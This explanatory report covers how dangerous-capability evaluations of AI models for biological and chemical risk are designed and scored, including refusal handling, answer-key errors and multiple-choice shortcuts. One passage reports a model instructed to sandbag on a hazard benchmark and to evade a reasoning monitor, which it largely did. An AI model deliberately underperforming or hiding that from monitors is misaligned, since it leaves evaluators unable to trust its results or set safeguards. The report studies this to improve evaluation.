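# Multiple-choice scoring and expert judgement in assessments of dangerous AI capabilities

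## What hazard assessments ask and how answers can be scored

A dangerous-capability assessment is a set of tests meant to show whether an AI system could give someone real help in causing mass harm. Developers run these assessments on their own systems, mostly before release, and government institutes and nonprofits run them too. For biological and chemical weapons, the tests range from automatically scored question sets to laboratory trials with human volunteers.

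Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a system needs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers specify in advance some capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then test whether a new system has any of them. For example, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* that Anthropic kept light rules on biology questions for older models such as Claude Opus 4, which it judged unable to help a skilled user much with dangerous research. The company brought in tighter rules, over a wider range of questions, for newer models that can handle harder science.

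If an assessment overstates the danger, biologists lose a useful tool for no reason, and if it understates the danger, a hazardous system is released with weak safeguards. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds many of these tests, treats the second error as much worse.

### Novices with known threats, experts with new ones

How much a given answer helps depends on who receives it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of six companies and found slight variations on one core question: could the system significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have? The worry is about known agents. The science already exists, and the system might supply the skill that a novice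 lacks. (Information alone may not be enough, as the Forum points out, since a novice would also need a laboratory and materials.)

A trained specialist needs less of that help, but the fear is that a system could help them make something new and more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the two cases by level. "High" means meaningful help for novices with known threats, while "Critical" covers help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or a system that completes the full engineering cycle without a human. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes medium-impact weapons in the hands of low- and moderate-skill actors from high-impact biological weapons in the hands of high-skill actors.

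The two cases call for different tests. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck on laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Its four tests for High therefore cover laboratory know-how and failed experiments. For Critical, it expects the obstacles to include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens, and it asks for predictions about proteins and viruses. Many working scientists could mark answers about why a standard procedure failed, but there may be no one who can mark answers about a design that nobody has made before.

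### The basic terms

*Uplift* is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what similar people achieve without it. Suppose forty people who have never baked try to make a loaf of bread, twenty with a chatbot and twenty with only a search engine. If fourteen people in the chatbot group succeed and nine in the search engine group do, the uplift is five in twenty, or 25 percentage points.

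The figure depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline is updated as free tools improve, each new system can show little uplift even while the absolute level of help keeps rising. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem, but it becomes less like the conditions an attacker would actually work in. The Forum leaves open which baseline to use and how much uplift counts as "significant".

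Most tests measure what the system can do alone, rather than uplift. They often use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that should need the same skills as a dangerous one. For example, OpenAI asks its models to predict how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect the way it works. These predictions are harmless, but the ability to make them might carry over to designing something harmful. OpenAI considers the SHP2 task more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a system that does badly on it probably lacks the more dangerous skill too, but a good score doesn't establish that a system has that skill.

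An *expert baseline* is the score that human specialists reach on the same test as the model. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with PhDs a test of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Their 80th-percentile score, which only the top fifth of them would beat, was 54%. OpenAI used this as its *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that a capability level may have been reached. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%. Its *refusal-adjusted score*, an upper bound that counts refused questions as correct, was 45.37%.

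Most such thresholds are best described as "indicative". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting these tests, distinguishes stronger thresholds that "rule in" or "rule out" a capability with high confidence. It gives a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting where human novices score 60%. A system that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because picking answers is much easier than guiding real work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill, and a reason to test further.

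The last term, the *grading ceiling*, is the level of quality above which the available graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A club chess player can spot a beginner's blunder but may have no idea which of two candidate moves from a world championship game is better. Any marks he gives above his ceiling are noise. Donoughe, who wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* on leaving his post as head of SecureBio's AI group, expects biology to reach this ceiling. Once systems outperform the best scientists, he writes, the experts "cannot produce the needed ground truths".

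The grading ceiling differs from *saturation*, where scores are so high that a test no longer separates one system from another. Harder questions fix saturation as long as someone can still write and check them. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says that models have in many cases overtaken human experts within two years and that many of the tests are now "pretty much saturated". This makes it urgent to have enough people who can write harder questions.

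### Kinds of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological evaluations by method. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that can be used to compare systems. In red-team exercises, people (often specialists) play the attacker and probe a system over many exchanges, following up whatever looks promising. Controlled studies measure uplift directly by giving the system to one group of participants and not to another. The Forum also sorts evaluations by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge tied to some stage of making a weapon, and the ability to carry out steps without a human.

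Developers combine these methods according to how worrying the system looks. A relative assessment, in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, only checks whether a new model scores below an older one already judged safe. If it does not, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a specific skill that specialists think attackers currently lack and need. In a threat simulation, the most extensive method, novices attempt a harmless imitation of much of the whole process, with and without the model. In practice, developers don't always follow this order strictly, and the categories overlap.

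Assessments rely on benchmarks largely because of cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to trust costs millions. A benchmark can also be run again on every new model. The essay ranks benchmarks and other computer-based tests above arguments from first principles and below real-world uplift studies, much as test-tube experiments in drug research rank below clinical trials. Benchmarks are also easier for outsiders to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that they usually come with example questions, whereas published accounts of other evaluations gave too little information to tell what a result meant.

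### Response form and source of truth

A tester has to decide separately on the form of the response and the source of truth. The form determines whether the system selects from listed options or writes its own answer. The source of truth is whatever settles whether an answer is right. It can be an *answer key* that an expert wrote, the result of an experiment, or the opinion of a grader who reads the answer afterwards. Discussions of these tests often conflate the two decisions by treating multiple choice and expert judgement as alternatives.

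The same subject matter can be tested in different formats. RAND, an American research organisation, tested models on two sets of biological design questions, each in both multiple-choice and open-ended format. The 108 protocol questions mentioned above were originally multiple choice, but OpenAI removed the options to make them harder and more realistic. Collections such as World-class Biology, which OpenAI used in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), are the furthest from multiple choice. Its 70 open questions need expertise that only a few people have, and each comes with a rubric, a list of written criteria for the grader.

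| Source of truth | Selected response | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's key | OpenAI's 60 four-option questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | A short written fix for a laboratory protocol that contains a deliberate error |
| An experimental result | Picking out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, where laboratory data give the answer | Numerical predictions for altered SHP2 proteins, which a program compares with unpublished measurements |
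| A grader's judgement | Rare. An invented case: the system picks the better of two research plans, and a panel then debates the pick | World-class Biology answers, which a grader marks against a rubric |

A *closed-form test* has answers that a program or a clerk can score against a fixed key. Everything in the left-hand column except the invented case is closed-form, and so are the SHP2 predictions, because a predicted number can be checked for closeness to the measurement. An *open-ended task* asks for an explanation, plan or design that has no single correct wording. The protocol fixes are borderline because whoever wrote the task knows what the error was, but someone or something still has to judge whether a differently worded fix is equivalent.

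The highest level of ability a test can measure depends mostly on where its correct answers come from. A multiple-choice question can be too hard for any living expert if an experiment supplies the answer, whereas an essay question cannot measure ability beyond its grader's knowledge. Donoughe therefore favours prediction tasks whose answers can be checked against real-world results. He adds that a major limitation of this approach is that it does not work for new ideas, judgements or research directions, whose worth may take years to show.

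Automatic scoring can also rely on an unreliable source of truth. OpenAI has retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences and another AI model predicted how well they would bind. The scores were exact, but they measured agreement with the predictor, so a more capable system might raise its scores by copying the predictor's mistakes.

### Why the choice is hard

Biology and chemistry capabilities are harder to assess than cyber ones. A tester can run a cyber exploit on an isolated machine to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly test a weapon plan by carrying it out. Some parts of the work can be tested, and Cai reports that SecureBio has checked some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory. To assess a whole plan, the tester must rely on fixed questions about the knowledge behind it or on someone's opinion of the text.

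Fixed questions are cheap, and any two people who mark them get the same score. But they may test the wrong thing, because an attacker does not get four options that include the right answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the options narrow the possible answers and can contain patterns that give the right one away, and that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended tests. Developers have the same reservation about their own results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model's performance on 408 four-option chemistry questions, cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

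Figures in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* suggest that the gap between test scores and practical help could be wide. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61% on a troubleshooting test where leading virologists averaged 22%. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience of biology a set of laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet. Nine successes in all are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the trial did not cover models released since. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high test score translates directly into help in the laboratory.

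Free responses come closer to what a real user would ask for, but they need a competent judge and are not necessarily a stricter test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some designers have found multiple-selection questions, where the system must mark every correct statement without knowing how many there are, harder than open-ended versions of the same material, because fluent writing can hide gaps in knowledge. Judges may also be unable to reach a verdict. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, one response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether the approach would work in practice.

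## How multiple-choice and exact-answer tests are built and scored

When a program compares each answer with a key, scoring requires no human judgement. Before that, experts write the questions, decide the correct answers and take the test themselves to provide a baseline for the model's score. Mistakes at any of these stages affect the published score, as do some scoring decisions that seem clerical, especially how to count questions that a model refuses to answer.

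### From textbook questions to laboratory problems

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is the older and more textbook-like design. It is a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe how academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack. They then wrote questions about the knowledge that such an attacker would need, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The set cost over $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 for each of the 4,157 questions in this version. (The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668, so scores on the two may not be strictly comparable.)

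Because WMDP's questions are public, they don't directly cover the most hazardous knowledge. They cover material close to it, such as earlier research that it builds on or single components of it. As with other proxy tasks, a low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. WMDP was therefore a reasonable test for weak models, but it is much less useful now that OpenAI reports a score of 84.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a sample of 400 questions.

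SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to test knowledge that textbooks leave out. Each question describes a laboratory problem, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. They had at least a year of graduate-level research experience each, and just under six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, so writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with a web search, and removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test covers standard methods that researchers use every day, and SecureBio excluded a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

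### Scoring a set of statements

Each virology question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Take a harmless question in the same format, about a bicycle whose gears slip. The statements blame (A) a worn chain, (B) a stretched cable, (C) a soft tyre and (D) a rubbing brake, and the key is A and B. A model that marks only A gets nothing, and so does a model that marks A, B and C. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection writes this rule as

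Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model marked. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

The format makes lucky guesses rare. A random pick from k options is right 1/k of the time, which is 25% on WMDP. With n statements that can each be marked or left blank, there are 2ⁿ possible selections and only one is right, so the chance of guessing it is 1/2ⁿ, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten. The model isn't told how many statements are true. If it were told that exactly two of the four bicycle statements were true, there would be only six pairs to choose from, and the chance would rise to about 17%.

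Requiring every statement in a question to be judged correctly also makes scores look low. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. They would get a four-statement question fully right 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and a ten-statement question only 35% of the time. By the same calculation, the virologists' average of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 69% of statements correctly if every question had four statements, or 86% if every question had ten. These figures are rough because real mistakes aren't independent, but they show that an expert who scores 22% on this test can still judge most statements correctly.

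For ordinary multiple choice there is a standard correction for guessing:

Corrected score = (right answers − wrong answers/(k − 1)) / N

A student who knows 40 answers on a 60-question test with four options per question, and guesses the other 20, should expect to guess 5 right and 15 wrong, for a total of 45 right answers. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer brings her score back to 40. This correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which is seldom true, since a student who can rule out two of the options will guess right half the time. It also doesn't account for clues in the wording of the options. The virology test needs little correction because blind guessing earns so few points on it.

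A program can also misread an answer. Reflection told models to reply in a fixed pattern whose placeholder contained a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The scoring software then treated clear answers as missing until Reflection stripped the sign out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a similar problem at Meta, where two of the company's models sometimes formatted their choices badly and Meta used another language model to extract them before scoring. When a test asks for an exact word or number, the tester must also decide which spellings and units to accept and how close a number must be. Errors in these steps mostly lower scores, so a careless tester will tend to underestimate the model.

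### The expert baseline and the threshold

To find out how well people do, SecureBio gave the virology test to 36 experts. Each one answered only a subset of questions, chosen to fit the areas that they had named as their own expertise. They averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this up to 31%, treats it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and uses it as the indicative threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used the test with novices too, but the baseline is for specialists only.)

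The 31% threshold is less certain than it looks, because with 36 experts the 80th percentile depends on the scores of about seven people, each of whom answered only part of the test. Suppose, for illustration, that every expert answered 20 questions and had the same 22% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would spread out their scores and put the 80th percentile at about 30%. Some of the gap between the average expert and the top fifth could therefore be noise, in which case the threshold is higher than the real skill of the people it is supposed to represent.

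A second mismatch, which has the opposite effect, is that models answer the whole test, whereas the experts answered questions from their best areas. SecureBio also made the fairer comparison by scoring a model and an expert on the same subset of questions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33.6% on the whole test, which is above OpenAI's threshold, but it ranked in the 75th percentile of experts on the matched subsets, just short of the top fifth.

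Neither problem changes the result for recent models, because they outscore the experts by too wide a margin. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on their own questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests, including the virology one.

Comparing published scores requires knowing which version of the test they come from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists 350 questions, while its card for Astra two months later lists 322, with the same 31% threshold in both. SecureBio has since released a revised version with 279 questions. Reflection used only the 107 of those without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The revision seems not to have changed the difficulty much, at least for one model. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of Astra at 57.8% on the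 old test and 57.7% on the new one.

### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions that its writers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this is the standard error of a proportion:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the score and N the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the score lands within two standard errors of the one that the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For Astra's 55.78% on 322 virology questions, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The 31% threshold is almost nine standard errors below the score, so sampling error can't explain the result.

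Rankings are a different matter. Reflection's model Beam scored 52% on the 107 text-only questions and tied for third among 13 models, while the leader, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. The standard error on a score of 52% with 107 questions is 4.8 points, which is more than the gap between them. (Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be sharper than this, but the ranking alone is weak evidence that either is better at virology.)

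Testers often run a model several times and average the results. This helps less than one might expect. Meta points out that its confidence intervals merge two kinds of uncertainty, one from the limited number of questions and one from the variation in a model's answers when it sees the same question again. Suppose that a model has a probability q of answering a given question correctly, and that q differs from question to question. With R runs,

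Variance of the score = (variance of q)/N + (average of q(1 − q))/(N × R)

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. If a model gives the same answer every time, q is always 0 or 1, the second term is zero, and repeating the test doesn't help. Reflection ran each model three times, but three runs on 107 questions give a less precise score than one run on 321 questions. Only adding questions reduces both terms, and it costs more than adding runs.

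### Sixty questions and sixteen refusals

OpenAI wrote the 60 four-option questions in its tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It never published them, so models should not have seen the answers in training. The tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to anyone outside the field, and answering them would mean tracking down papers' authors or knowing the right people. Only people who have tried the procedure are supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. The indicative threshold is 80%, or 48 correct answers.

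GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60. It also refused many questions or gave cautious replies that didn't fully answer them. Counting all of those as correct raises the score to 90.00%, equivalent to 54 right answers. Assuming no refusal earned credit in the first score, the model refused or didn't fully answer 16 questions and got 6 others wrong.

Testers handle refusals in three ways. Reflection doesn't identify refusals on its multiple-choice tests, so it scores them as wrong. SecureBio leaves them out and reports accuracy on the remaining questions. OpenAI publishes both the plain score and the refusal-adjusted one. The table below shows how the choice affects Astra's results, where C is the number of right answers, R the number of refusals and N the number of questions. The middle row is calculated from OpenAI's other two figures.

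| Refusals count as | Formula | Tacit-knowledge test (threshold 80%) | Virology test (threshold 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | C/N | 63.33% | 55.78% |
| Left out | C/(N − R) | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| Correct | (C + R)/N | 90.00% | 63.11% |

The choice matters little on the virology test, but on the tacit-knowledge test it determines whether the model scores above the threshold or well below it.

Sampling error is smaller, though not negligible with so few questions. The standard error is 6.2 points for the plain score and 3.9 points for the adjusted one. A 95% interval around the plain score runs from about 51% to 76%, which is entirely below the threshold. For the adjusted score the simple formula is unreliable, because 90% is close to the maximum. A Wilson interval, which copes better near the ends of the scale, runs from just under 80% to 95%. The treatment of refusals moves the score by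 26.7 points, more than four times the larger standard error. (The correction for guessing hardly matters here. A refusal isn't a guess, so the correction takes only 6/3 = 2 questions off the 38.)

Whether the model would pass the 80% threshold depends on how it would have answered the 16 questions it refused. It would need to get 10 of them right, or 62.5%, to reach the required 48. Blind guessing would give it 4, for a total of 70%. If it did as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would get about 14 and pass comfortably. The refused questions might be harder than average, since a model trained to be careful will presumably refuse the most hazardous ones, but they would have to be a good deal harder to bring it under 80%. So the model is probably above the threshold, though 90% is an upper bound and shouldn't be quoted as its ability.

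Comparisons over time have the same problem. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on this test, or 83.8% with refusals counted as correct. From GPT-5.4 to Astra, the plain score fell slightly and the adjusted score rose by 6 points. Neither change is good evidence about the models' knowledge of biology. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more often. The best score in the GPT-5.6 family was 84.1%, lower than the older GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI suggested that the test might be saturated and that the difference might be noise, and it is now considering retiring the test.

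A cleaner solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI reports such results for its Critical-level tests, where it has deliberately trained the public model to decline. This removes most of the guesswork about refusals, as long as the difference in training hasn't also changed the model's abilities.

A model could also give wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This is harder to see than a refusal, and no adjustment of the score would reveal it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on WMDP, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it sandbags in real assessments. But it does mean that a low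 score on a closed-form test is reassuring only if the tester has another reason to believe the model was trying.

### The limit moves to the key

Closed-form tests have a grading ceiling set by the accuracy of the answer key. A program can mark an answer of any quality, but if the key is wrong, it will mark a correct answer as a mistake.

A question writer can provide correct answers to harder questions than a grader of the same ability could judge. A virologist who writes about a failed experiment from her own laboratory may know what fixed it because she was there. She also has time to check her answer, and reviewers to catch her mistakes. A grader reading an unfamiliar plan has none of these advantages. A test can therefore have a sound answer key even if most experts who take it do badly, and a model that outscores every expert in the baseline does not necessarily know more than the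 people who wrote the questions.

SecureBio describes each virology question as representing "a few virologists' consensus" on how to solve a problem. It concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it. The models' scores suggest that the answer keys are not arbitrary, even though the experts scored 22.1%. Chance is between 0.1% and 6.25%, so a model that matches the key on more than half of the questions must be responding to something that also guided the question writers. If wrong keys were random slips, a model would hardly ever match them, so slips can affect at most about 44% of the questions on which Astra scored 55.78%, and the true figure may be far lower.

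A shared misconception is harder to rule out. If most virologists believe something false, the answer key may contain it, and a model trained on their papers may repeat it and be marked correct. SecureBio reports a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. Either the models or the experts share a mistake in these cases, and the score can't be used to tell which.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions. A system that answers every question correctly then scores 90%. A weaker system that gets 92% of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats the question writers' mistakes on all the wrongly keyed ones scores 0.9 × 92% + 10% = 92.8%, so the test ranks it above the perfect system. If the errors in the key were random slips that the weaker system didn't repeat, the perfect system would still rank higher, but it could not score above 90%. The scores alone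 would not distinguish this from a test whose last few questions are very hard. Astra was marked wrong on only about 6 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, and a handful of errors in the key would be enough to account for all of them.

A common defence against errors in the answer key is to ask several experts and take the most common answer, which works well for occasional slips. If seven experts choose independently between two answers, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if a widespread misconception lowers each expert's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 13% of the time, and pooling makes the key less reliable than a single expert's opinion. A system that had overtaken the experts would stand out on these questions, but a consensus key would usually mark its correct answers wrong.

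OpenAI's 80% threshold may have a weakness of this kind. OpenAI calls it a "consensus expert baseline" and explains that it treats the most common expert response to each question as correct. This could mean that the experts' most common answers are the key, in which case a system loses points for a correct answer that differs from theirs. It could also mean that the question writers had their own key, and the panel's most common answer matched it on 48 of the 60 questions. In that case, at least one of the two was wrong on each of the other 12.

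Filtering out easy questions can increase the proportion that have wrong answer keys. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which is a sensible way to keep out trivia. But a non-expert who finds the true answer to a wrongly keyed question will not match the key, so the question will be kept as a hard one. Peer review then has to catch these errors.

A fair audit of an answer key needs a random sample of all the questions, and reviewers who give their own answers before they see the key. Asking new experts to review only the questions that strong models get "wrong" finds some errors, but the corrections can only raise the models' scores, because nobody checks the questions where the models and the key agree and could share a misconception. Even in a fair audit, the reviewers come from the same field as the question writers and have probably read the same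 papers, so they may share the writers' misconceptions.

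## How far multiple-choice scores reflect recall

Even when the answer key is right, a correct choice doesn't show how the test-taker reached it. Critics of closed-form tests often complain that they mostly probe recall. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues argue that many biology benchmarks test only what a model knows, not how it can apply that knowledge. This complaint fits some tests much better than others, and it leaves out several ways a model can answer correctly without recalling anything.

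### Several ways to earn one mark

Why does bread dough rise more slowly in a cold kitchen?

- A. Cold air contains less oxygen.
- B. Yeast ferments sugar more slowly in the cold, so it gives off less gas.
- C. Flour doesn't absorb cold water.
- D. Salt turns back into crystals.

The key is B, and a test-taker can get there in at least five ways.

| Route | What the test-taker does | Works without the options? |
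|---|---|---|
| Recall | Remembers reading that cold slows yeast down | Yes |
| Recognition | Couldn't have produced the explanation, but finds B familiar | No |
| Elimination | Knows that A, C and D are false, and takes what is left | No |
| Reasoning | Knows that yeast is alive, that its gas lifts the dough and that cold slows most living things, and works out the rest | Yes |
| Cue in the wording | Knows nothing about bread, and picks the longest option | No |

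Real users don't give a model a list of possible answers, so a multiple-choice score overstates how much the model could help them if it includes marks earned by recognising the right option, eliminating wrong ones or using cues in the wording. Removing the options prevents this, but the model can still answer by either recall or reasoning. To tell those two apart, a tester needs questions whose answers the model can't have read.

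### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. To check that the models lacked this knowledge, they looked for ways to score well on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without it. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. When they showed three larger models only the four options, without the question, the models scored 50.1%, 51.4% and 54.7%. The highest scorer's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so that model probably hadn't memorised the questions.

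All three models picked the right option on the same 405 questions. The overlap would have been about 180 if their successes had been unrelated, so they were presumably responding to the same clues. Recognizing some of those clues may take real knowledge. For example, each wrong option in the baking question is false on its own, so a baker could pick out B without seeing the question. The longest-option rule is clearer evidence of a flaw in the test because it requires no knowledge of biology.

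Dropping the 405 questions left a filtered version of 868. On this version, the scores of seven small models without the biology filter fell by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. This drop probably overstates the effect of the shortcuts, since questions that three models can answer from the options alone may also be easier than average for a model that knows the subject. The shortcuts inflate WMDP scores, but they can't explain a score of 85%, because models that see only the options get barely more than half right. They also seem to make little difference to comparisons between similar models.

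Shortcuts matter more when the tester wants to show that a model *lacks* knowledge. On the 405 shortcut questions, the more strictly filtered of O'Brien and colleagues' models scored 49%, almost twice the guessing rate. On the other 868 it scored 35%, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues then hid the options from the models, using a "cloze" format on the 1,076 questions that allowed it. In this format, the software measures the probability the model assigns to each option separately as an answer to the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The filtered model dropped to 24%, about what guessing would give, and the unfiltered one scored 36%. A tester who looked only at the original multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the filtered model knew a fair amount.

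The 868 remaining questions may not be free of cues either. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) went beyond prompting and trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark that draws on human examinations, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. A language model had written the extra wrong options, which apparently added enough cues to offset the lower chance of guessing correctly.

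HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, shows how hard it is to clean up such a test. Other researchers had published a corrected subset on which prompted models were worse at guessing from the options. The trained model scored 87% on the original and 93% on the corrected subset. O'Brien and colleagues also used prompted models to find the shortcut questions in WMDP, so a trained one might well find more. (This shows only that the cues exist. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily rely on them when it can see the question.)

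### Taking the options away

A more direct approach is to ask the question without the options and compare the free answer with the key. Chandak and colleagues did this with several benchmarks, using a second language model to judge whether the two matched. They then measured how closely each way of scoring agreed with a trustworthy verdict on the free answers, using a statistic called Scott's π:

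π = (A − E)/(1 − E)

A is the proportion of answers on which the two verdicts agree, and E is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0.

The clearest results come from hard mathematics problems, where a program can check a free answer by fixed rules. Ordinary multiple choice reached a π of only 0.26. About 85% of its errors were cases where the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without the options. Cloze did worse, with a π of 0.07, so its results were nearly unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. This makes a low cloze score weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. It doesn't invalidate O'Brien and colleagues' cloze scores, because mathematics needs a chain of working and WMDP mostly needs facts.

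Chandak and colleagues also tried a format in which the model judges every option separately and must accept the right one and reject the rest. SecureBio's virology test uses much the same rule. This format corrected the inflated average score, bringing it to around 50%, compared with 52% for free answers, but π was only 0.43. With averages like these, that corresponds to agreement on about 72% of questions, so the format still gave the wrong result on more than a quarter of them. If the same holds in virology, a score on this format could be a fair estimate of overall ability but a poor guide to which problems the model can handle.

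Language models also did worse without the options on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. GPQA's designers had taken explicit measures against options-only shortcuts, so much of the drop probably comes from losing legitimate help. For example, Chandak and colleagues describe how models usually try to solve the question first, and if their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. The list therefore helps a model notice when it has made a mistake, and a real request would include nothing similar.

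Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options, either because the options show what kind of answer the writer wants or because several answers are correct and only one is listed. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two human annotators judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and shifted the balance towards science and mathematics. They measured the drop only on the remaining questions, which may not be typical.

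Open-ended questions aren't always harder than questions with listed options. Epoch AI notes that SecureBio designed the virology test to work in three formats, and that the select-all version was harder for models than both the ordinary multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

### Choosing software with and without a list

Lee and colleagues compared formats on material closer to biosecurity. They wrote 61 questions about which biological software suits a given job. Of these, 32 are plain questions about what a program does, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 describe a design scenario with a specific goal and some degree of risk. Each question appeared once with a list of 53 program names and once with no list, and seven models answered every version three times, for a total of 2,562 attempts. All the models could search the web. (The study also had models operate two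 such programs, which is a different kind of test.)

On the plain questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% when given the answer options, and all seven scored only marginally lower without them. Every model did worse on the scenario questions, where the options again generally helped. Accuracy fell more when questions were set in a scenario than when the options were removed.

The small effect of the list contrasts with the GPQA result, and several features of the study could explain it. The options were names without descriptions, so a model couldn't spot the answer by its longer wording and had little to recognise if it didn't already know the program. A model that could search the web could also build its own list. Lee and colleagues also scored free answers more generously, accepting programs outside the key if they were suitable and specific enough, whereas a model given the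 list had to choose a program in the key. This is sensible, but it makes the free-answer version easier than a strict conversion would be.

The number of questions is also small. At a score of 80% on 32 questions, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so a slight gap for any one model is weak evidence. All seven gaps were in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, but the models answered the same questions, so a few questions that are hard to answer without a list of options could have lowered all seven scores.

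The scenario result doesn't prove that models know the tools but can't apply that knowledge. Lee and colleagues wrote the scenario questions separately instead of adding a scenario to each plain question, so the scenario set may simply be harder, as they acknowledge. Scores were also lowered by what they call denials, where the model refused or a content filter blocked the attempt. Denials were common on the scenario questions, especially for the four closed-weight models.

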